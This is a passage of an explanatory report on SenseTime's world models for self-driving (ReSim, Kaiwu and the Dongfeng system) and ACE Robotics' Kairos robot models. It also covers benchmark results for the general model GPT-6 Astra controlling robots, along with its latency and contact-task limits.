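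Yang and colleagues added 88,000 clips from CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, to about four million clips of real driving. Some of the CARLA clips came from a program that chose its steering and speed at random, so they included the accidents and departures from the road that the human recordings lacked. On recordings from Waymo that the model had never seen, the extra clips cut the error in following a given path from 1.18 to 0.86. Human judges also preferred the model's videos of dangerous driving. Xu had proposed world models as a way to avoid the sim-to-real gap of conventional simulators, but here clips from a conventional simulator made the world model more reliable on real roads.

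ReSim is independent of SenseAuto's products, though Jiazhi Yang, Li Chen, Xiaosong Jia and Hongyang Li worked on both it and UniAD. It gives a fair idea of how much a world model can help on NAVSIM, a standard test based on real recordings. NAVSIM scores a few seconds of planned driving from 0 to 100. A plan scores 0 if it causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, it earns points for progress, keeping a safe time gap and comfort.

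Yang and colleagues used ReSim to predict the next four seconds of front-camera video, and a second program converted the video into a path. This method scored 86.6, against 84.6 for the best earlier planner that used a world model and 83.4 for UniAD. With the real future video, the second program scored 90.8, so better prediction could add at most about four points with this method.

The gain was much larger when the world model was used to choose between plans. The researchers picked 300 hard situations in which one of two driving systems failed and the other succeeded. On their own, the two systems scored 47.7 and 47.2. Averaging their paths gave 66.8, and using ReSim to predict the result of each path and choose the better one gave 74.1. A perfect choice would have scored 94.2. The choice of cases favours the method, since one of the two plans was always good, but the result shows that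 a world model can identify some bad plans before a car carries them out.

SenseAuto says R-UniAD does reinforcement learning inside the world model, which none of this work involved. Yang and colleagues wrote that how to train a driver inside a world model was "yet to be discovered". The nearest measured evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Hao Gao and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the chipmaker Horizon Robotics. They used reinforcement learning inside photorealistic 3D reconstructions of recorded streets and reported a collision rate about a third that of systems trained by imitation. This is encouraging for SenseAuto's general approach, but the researchers' software had access to the position of every other vehicle and could detect collisions directly. The other vehicles also did not react, and the researchers tested the system in reconstructions too.

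### The Dongfeng system

SenseAuto's first driving system built on Horizon's J6M chip went into production on 30 March 2025. It used seven cameras and initially worked only on motorways, according to 42HOW's *Why Is SenseTime's Jueying a Milestone for Autonomous Driving?* (2025). The first cars to carry it were GAC Trumpchi models. SenseTime expected the first end-to-end cars, based on Nvidia's Thor chip, to reach production by the end of 2025, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2025* (2025). Zhang reported that UniAD would go to the carmaker Dongfeng in the fourth quarter.

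On 4 February 2026, SenseAuto and Dongfeng announced what they called the industry's first mass-production system for generative driving. Gasgoo's *SenseAuto and Dongfeng Unveil Industry's First Generative Intelligent Driving System* (2026) describes a single end-to-end model that trains by reinforcement learning in Kaiwu and plans with diffusion. A diffusion model refines random noise step by step, here into a path for the car, and different noise can lead to different paths. This helps when the car could pass a parked van on either side. A diffusion model can propose both routes and choose one, while a system trained to give one average answer may steer between them, towards the van.

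Gasgoo says that in Wuhan the system changed lanes smoothly at tunnel exits, drove along narrow unmarked roads, and crossed crowded intersections almost as decisively as a human. 42HOW's *Is DFAC's AI Driving Ready to Revolutionize?* (2026) adds that Wuhan is called a "devil's testing ground" because of its aggressive drivers. Neither report says how far the system drove, how many times a person had to take over, or how many attempts failed.

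Neither names a car, a price or a date of sale, but both say that Dongfeng will use the system in several models. That was still a plan five weeks after the end of the year in which Wang had "no plan B". There is no good evidence that buyers can get a Dongfeng car with this system yet.

Dongfeng's Yipai 007+, which gained city driving in a software update reported in June 2026, may not use SenseAuto's system. Internet Info Agency's *Tianyuan Auto Launches T200 Urban NOA with Domestic Chip, Map-Free Solution* (2026) does not name SenseAuto as the supplier, and the car has a lidar (a laser scanner), which SenseAuto leaves out of its own end-to-end design. The report gives a success rate above 97% for turns at intersections, but that figure means little without more detail, since a failure could be a harmless request for the driver's help or something much worse. If the rate were exactly 97%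 and each turn were independent, a journey with ten turns would go without a failure only about 74% of the time.

Other figures for SenseAuto measure different things. 42HOW's *How Will 'Sage Box' Transform Future Smart Cars?* (2026) puts its total deliveries by the end of 2025 at nearly 5.5 million vehicles across 188 models. That total covers the whole business, which for years earned most of its money from cabin software. SenseTime (2025) publicised a white paper by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that ranked Kaiwu first among Chinese world models. The white paper also says that world models can save nearly 50% of costs, but this claim is about the technology in general.

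SenseTime calls Kaiwu the first interactive world model in mass production, but its competitors make similar claims. *World models new driver for auto autonomy* (Li, 2025) reports that the carmaker Nio has had a world model in its cars since May 2025. Nio's model runs while the car is driving, simulating 216 possible futures in a tenth of a second and picking a path. At the Beijing motor show in April 2026, the self-driving company Momenta announced mass production of its own reinforcement-learning world model, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* (2026).

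At that show, SenseAuto presented R-UniAD 2.0, which also takes spoken-style instructions, and a robotaxi made with the ride-hailing company T3, due to begin trials before the end of the year. The business review in the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* contains no driving results and does not mention SenseAuto.

Xu gave no crash or takeover rates in his 2025 speech and proposed no safety test for a system trained in Kaiwu. SenseAuto gave no such rates when it launched R-UniAD or the Dongfeng system. It would help if SenseAuto published takeovers and crashes per million kilometres on ordinary roads, with the conditions and the software version. It could also test Kaiwu itself by staging cut-ins with dummy vehicles on a closed track, giving the world model the same opening scene, steering and braking, and counting how often it correctly predicts a collision.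 A low score would be a reason to distrust training in Kaiwu, however realistic the video looked.

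## General-purpose robots: the Wuneng platform and ACE Robotics

At WAIC in July 2025, SenseTime also launched Wuneng, a software platform for other companies' robots, built mostly from its existing products. According to SenseTime, the perception software comes from SenseFoundry, its system for analysing city camera footage, and can run on a chip inside the robot. The navigation software comes from SenseAuto's end-to-end driving system and plans paths around obstacles for humanoid and four-legged robots. SenseNova models handle conversation, with a memory of earlier exchanges and some control over tone. Kaiwu generates video for training.

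Driving software is useful for robot navigation, because a robot dog and a car both have to reach a destination without hitting anything, but it is of little use for handling objects, which a robot hand must touch with the right force. The Kaiwu examples in SenseTime's launch announcement all showed roads, including one in which the model replaced a saloon car with a van.

SenseTime's humanoid demonstration did not involve handling objects either. The robot gave an AI-generated presentation about the film *The Litchi Road*, in tones that ranged from humorous to formal. This showed that Wuneng could make a robot an expressive speaker, but the presentation did not require a robot's body.

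Xu said at the launch that combining world models with embodied AI marked "a shift from tools to agents". Unlike a tool, which carries out the step its user asks for, an agent works out its own steps towards a goal and changes them when something goes wrong. On its product page, SenseTime says Wuneng is meant to help robots explore, learn and evolve by themselves, but gives no example of a robot that improved with practice.

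### ACE Robotics

In practice, SenseTime's robot work passed to ACE Robotics, founded in the same month. Its chairman, Wang Xiaogang, remains an executive director of SenseTime. He does not mention Wuneng in either of his two long interviews about the company, KrASIA's *SenseTime deepens its push into embodied intelligence with ACE Robotics* (2025) and Cheng's *Why world models alone will not solve robotics' deployment problem* (mid-2026).

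ACE is a separate company with outside investors. On 15 June 2026, four months after its previous funding round, it announced another that brought the year's total to at least US$100 million. SenseCapital, an investment firm linked to SenseTime, was already a shareholder and invested more. Neither interview gives the size of SenseTime's own stake. ACE also depends on SenseTime for customers and software. Wang told KrASIA that hundreds of SenseFoundry functions built for fixed cameras would also work on moving robots.

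### Recording people instead of robots

To collect training data for a robot, a person usually steers it by remote control while a computer records the movements. This is slow, and the recordings suit only robots with a similar body. ACE instead records people working in ordinary surroundings. They wear cameras and touch-sensing gloves, while other cameras film them from outside. Wang said that vision alone may let a robot dance but does not prepare it to tighten a screw, which also requires force and friction.

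As evidence for the method, he cited EgoLife, a collection of more than 300 hours of human activity recorded by a team under Liu Ziwei. By mid-2026, ACE said it had a million hours, ten times the figure it gave for traditional collection with real robots. Xu measures training data by how long one person would need to produce it. At eight hours a day, recording a million hours would take about 340 years, compared with some 40,000 years to write GPT-3's training text, so by this measure ACE has less than a hundredth of what that language model had in 2020.

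Recordings of people also omit the actions a robot's motors would have to perform. A film of someone lifting a cup shows the state s before the lift and the state s′ after it, but not the corresponding motor action a. *Kairos* (2026), a technical paper whose authors include Wang, describes a three-stage training method to address this. The model first learns how objects move from general video, then how people act on purpose from recordings of them, and finally how a particular machine's actions change the scene from robot data. In the last stage, it learns to predict the scene and the actions together.

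Wang told Cheng that recordings from a five-fingered glove do not transfer directly to the grippers or three-fingered hands that some manufacturers fit to their robots. For now, ACE has to adjust its data collection to these designs. Wang would prefer manufacturers to design robots around movements that people can demonstrate, because otherwise there will be no data to drive the robots.

### What the Kairos tests measure

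ACE says Kairos 3.0 achieved the best results on four tests of embodied AI. ACE also released a four-billion-parameter version, small enough to run on the robot itself. It was reportedly the first open-source model of its size to control a robot while running on board.

The technical paper is more cautious about its results. It reports superior performance in predicting physically plausible video, following instructions and predicting actions, but calls these results "proxy evidence". It leaves for future work the questions that matter most to a robot's owner, such as whether the predictions match what happens on a real robot, whether the model can foresee failures, and whether training in the model improves a robot's performance. SenseAuto has left similar questions about Kaiwu unanswered.

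The paper does give a good account of what a robot's world model should be for. A robot reaching for a cup does not need to predict the grain of the table. It needs to know where the cup is, how heavy it is and whether it will slip. Suppose H is everything the robot has seen and done, Z is the summary that the model keeps, and J is the cost of the robot's next actions, including spills and collisions. The paper defines regret as

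regret = lowest expected J when planning from Z − lowest expected J when planning from H.

For example, suppose half the cups a robot carries are full. Carrying a cup slowly has a penalty of 2, while carrying it fast has a penalty of 1 if it is empty and 10 if it is full. If the robot has information on which cups are full, its lowest average penalty is 1.5. If the model's summary leaves this out, the best the robot can do is carry every cup slowly, for a penalty of 2. The regret is then 0.5, even if the model can generate a perfect picture of the cup.

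### Does predicting video teach physics?

This example also illustrates a dispute among world-model researchers in 2026. One camp trains models to predict future video in full, believing that a model has to learn physics to get the pictures right. The other trains them to predict a compressed description of the scene, called a latent state, that leaves out most of the picture.

Yu Kaicheng of Westlake University moved from the first camp to the second. In 雷锋网's *对话西湖大学于开丞* (2026), he said that many papers had shown generated video breaking the laws of physics, and that viewers do not mind. They notice a sixth finger but not a hand bent at a slightly impossible angle, and some training footage contains deliberately unreal effects. A robot that copies the impossible angle will drop a cup. Yu broadly agrees with Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of predicting pixels. He also has an interest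 in promoting his own latent model, which he says topped six rankings.

Wang takes a position between the two. He told Cheng that video generators don't understand physics and space, but he still wants a world model to generate video as well as understand and predict. *Kairos* likewise uses video generation in training but treats the compressed state as what matters.

A model may learn some physics from predicting video, though Yu is right that a convincing video doesn't prove the physics is correct. In the ReSim driving experiments, predicted video helped pick the safer of two plans, even though it was imperfect. To help settle the question, someone could train a video model and a latent model of the same size on the same recordings, then compare how often each correctly predicts a dropped or spilled cup.

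### Forecasts, and Xu's 2026 speech

In 2025 Wang told KrASIA that he expected robot dogs with ACE's navigation to be in wide industrial use within one to two years, followed by warehouse robots and, in the long term, home robots. By mid-2026, ACE's A1 module had moved beyond road inspection into hotels, unmanned shops and warehouses, according to Cheng, who does not give the number of robots. Wang also said that robots often run into problems after a few hundred hours of work because manufacturers bring out new models instead of fixing the old ones.

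He repeated the point about deployment at WAIC in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China's robot firms' lament*, quotes him as saying the hardest task was to connect hardware, data, models and real settings in a loop so that each improves the others, and that robots still worked in too few real settings to supply the data.

Xu's main speech at the same conference, by contrast, was about office assistants and video tools. A year earlier he had linked the shift "from tools to agents" to robots, but the agents he promoted this time were software. This fits where SenseTime's revenue comes from, and it left Wang to argue for robots.

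### The case for physical data

That case rests mainly on scarcity. Yao Maoqing of the robot maker AgiBot told Chen that data about the physical world was far from adequate compared with what language models use. In August 2026, Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reported similar views from the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Zhang Jianzhong, head of the chipmaker Moore Threads, gave the estimate in the headline. He said that most vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and instructions and output robot actions, have about seven billion parameters, while language models passed a hundred billion parameters years ago. Many teams train a VLA on a few dozen graphics chips or fewer.

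Zhang sells such chips and expects the next generation of models to need thousands of them. Another speaker, Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich, doubted that robots need so much data. His team's robots watch people slice bread or sort oranges, work out the purpose of the task, and can then pass what they learned on to other robots.

### GPT-6 Astra

Ten days after that report, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. It soon took first place on RoboDojo-Sim, a ranking of software that controls robot arms. According to 雷锋网, Astra had no special training for robots but achieved a higher average success rate over 42 tasks than 40 published robot systems. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that Astra held first place only briefly.

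A non-profit foundation runs the ranking without commercial funding. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated two-armed robot and tasks that test five abilities: coping with new surroundings, memory, precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions. In one memory task, the robot sees an object disappear on a conveyor belt and must later pick out a matching one.

In the official test, Astra attempted each task 50 times without seeing any demonstrations. It received pictures from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, and chose where the grippers should go. Ordinary motion-planning software then moved the joints.

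Astra ranked first even though its scores were low. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an improved way of using Astra scored 50.64 out of 100 on 30 of the 42 tasks, counting partial progress. This method beat the official Astra result by 20 to 27 points in every category, so Astra's own score on those tasks must have been between about 24 and 31. The strongest other system scored 33.68. Astra's lead in the ranking therefore depended on the other 12 tasks, on counting only complete successes, or on which systems had entered by then.

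SenseTime and ACE joined other teams in a much larger test, although they had good reason to worry about the result. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers 12 benchmarks and eight real robots. On RoboDojo, the researchers compared Astra with a version of Physical Intelligence's VLA, π0.5, that they had trained further for these tasks.

| Who controls the simulated robot | Success rate | Astra tokens, millions |
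|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 moves the arms | 5.83% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.6 |
| π0.5 proposes four moves at a time, Astra checks them | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.67% | 9.6 |
| Astra checks π0.5's moves, after studying demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.3 |

The second row counts against a common design in robotics, in which a language model plans and a specialised model does the rest, because the robot did better when Astra could correct each movement. With demonstrations and up to ten times the normal number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% without π0.5, mostly because it could detect its mistakes and try again.

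Astra had no demonstrations on real robots, but people wrote notes for it on things like joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes on where to grip. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one robot arm and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. With so few attempts, its true success rate with plugs could be as high as 24%, but that is still clearly lower than its success rate with rigid objects. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another group's tests, where Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice.

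These results contradict Wang's 2025 statement to KrASIA that robots with different bodies could not share a universal model, just as people and animals could not share a brain. A year later, researchers from his company and its partners found that one model could control all eight of their robots, from a single arm to a humanoid, without being trained for any of them.

It is harder to say what they mean for Xu's claim that the next large supply of training data must come from machines in the physical world. Astra fails most where contact and force matter, as the kitten experiment would suggest, but the remedy may be a sense of touch rather than more training. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (数智前线, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University experiment in which researchers gave Astra a few demonstrations and turned touch-sensor signals into images. On a set of contact tasks, its success rate rose from 76.3%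 with vision alone to 93.8%, and for pulling out a key it rose from 30% to 90%. Astra had lacked a sense of touch during these tasks, and it could use one without any retraining.

Demonstrations also help a great deal, but a few may be enough. On three real-robot tasks, Liu and colleagues raised Astra's average progress from 14.45 to 63.33 points with one demonstration and to 78.89 with three. This result is closer to Gordon Cheng's view than to a plan for a million hours of recordings. OpenAI has not fully disclosed Astra's training data, which may well include videos of robots. Astra had also become much better at building 3D models on a computer, and Williams attributes the interest in its robot skills to this improvement in spatial reasoning. If practice in software produced part of the skill, learning it requires less experience of the physical world than Xu supposed.

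### Too slow for the real world

The strongest objection to all this is that Astra is too slow. Yu told 雷锋网 that the physical world cannot wait. 数智前线 reports that Nvidia measured an average of 18.56 seconds per decision when Astra controlled a robot directly. Software that keeps a robot balanced may have to issue 50 commands a second, or one every 0.02 seconds, which makes Astra more than 900 times too slow. When somebody let it control a four-legged robot's walking at that rate, it lasted five seconds. On a BMW production line, loading a part takes 37 seconds, about as long as two of Astra's decisions.

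Most simulations pause while the model computes, but on real robots the SenseTime-linked researchers could not simply give Astra more time. A robotic hand overheated at 62 °C during repeated attempts to grasp an object, and a humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for the next decision. Putting a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost US$55, according to 数智前线.

A slow model can still direct a faster one. When the same researchers had Astra steer a humanoid through the manufacturer's walking software, which kept the robot balanced, the robot turned, walked to a target and stopped in all three attempts. Zeyu Shen of Princeton University told Williams that robots would probably need a small on-board model anyway, since the internet connection may fail. That need is the best opportunity for Kairos, whose smallest version runs on the robot, though ACE would have to show that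 Kairos handles contact better than a cheaper controller does.

General models are also improving quickly. On 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in 143 valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index from a company that evaluates robot software, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. It projects that if the recent pace holds, the best system will within a year complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, in minutes and for about US$12 each. That would be fast enough to clear a jammed machine, but far too slow and expensive for folding a family's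 laundry.

Wang has already started to adjust his view. In mid-2026 he told Cheng that only real human data could meet the needs of a world model. That September, after Astra's release, he said at a conference in Shanghai that Astra's output contained valuable data that might help foundation models develop faster.
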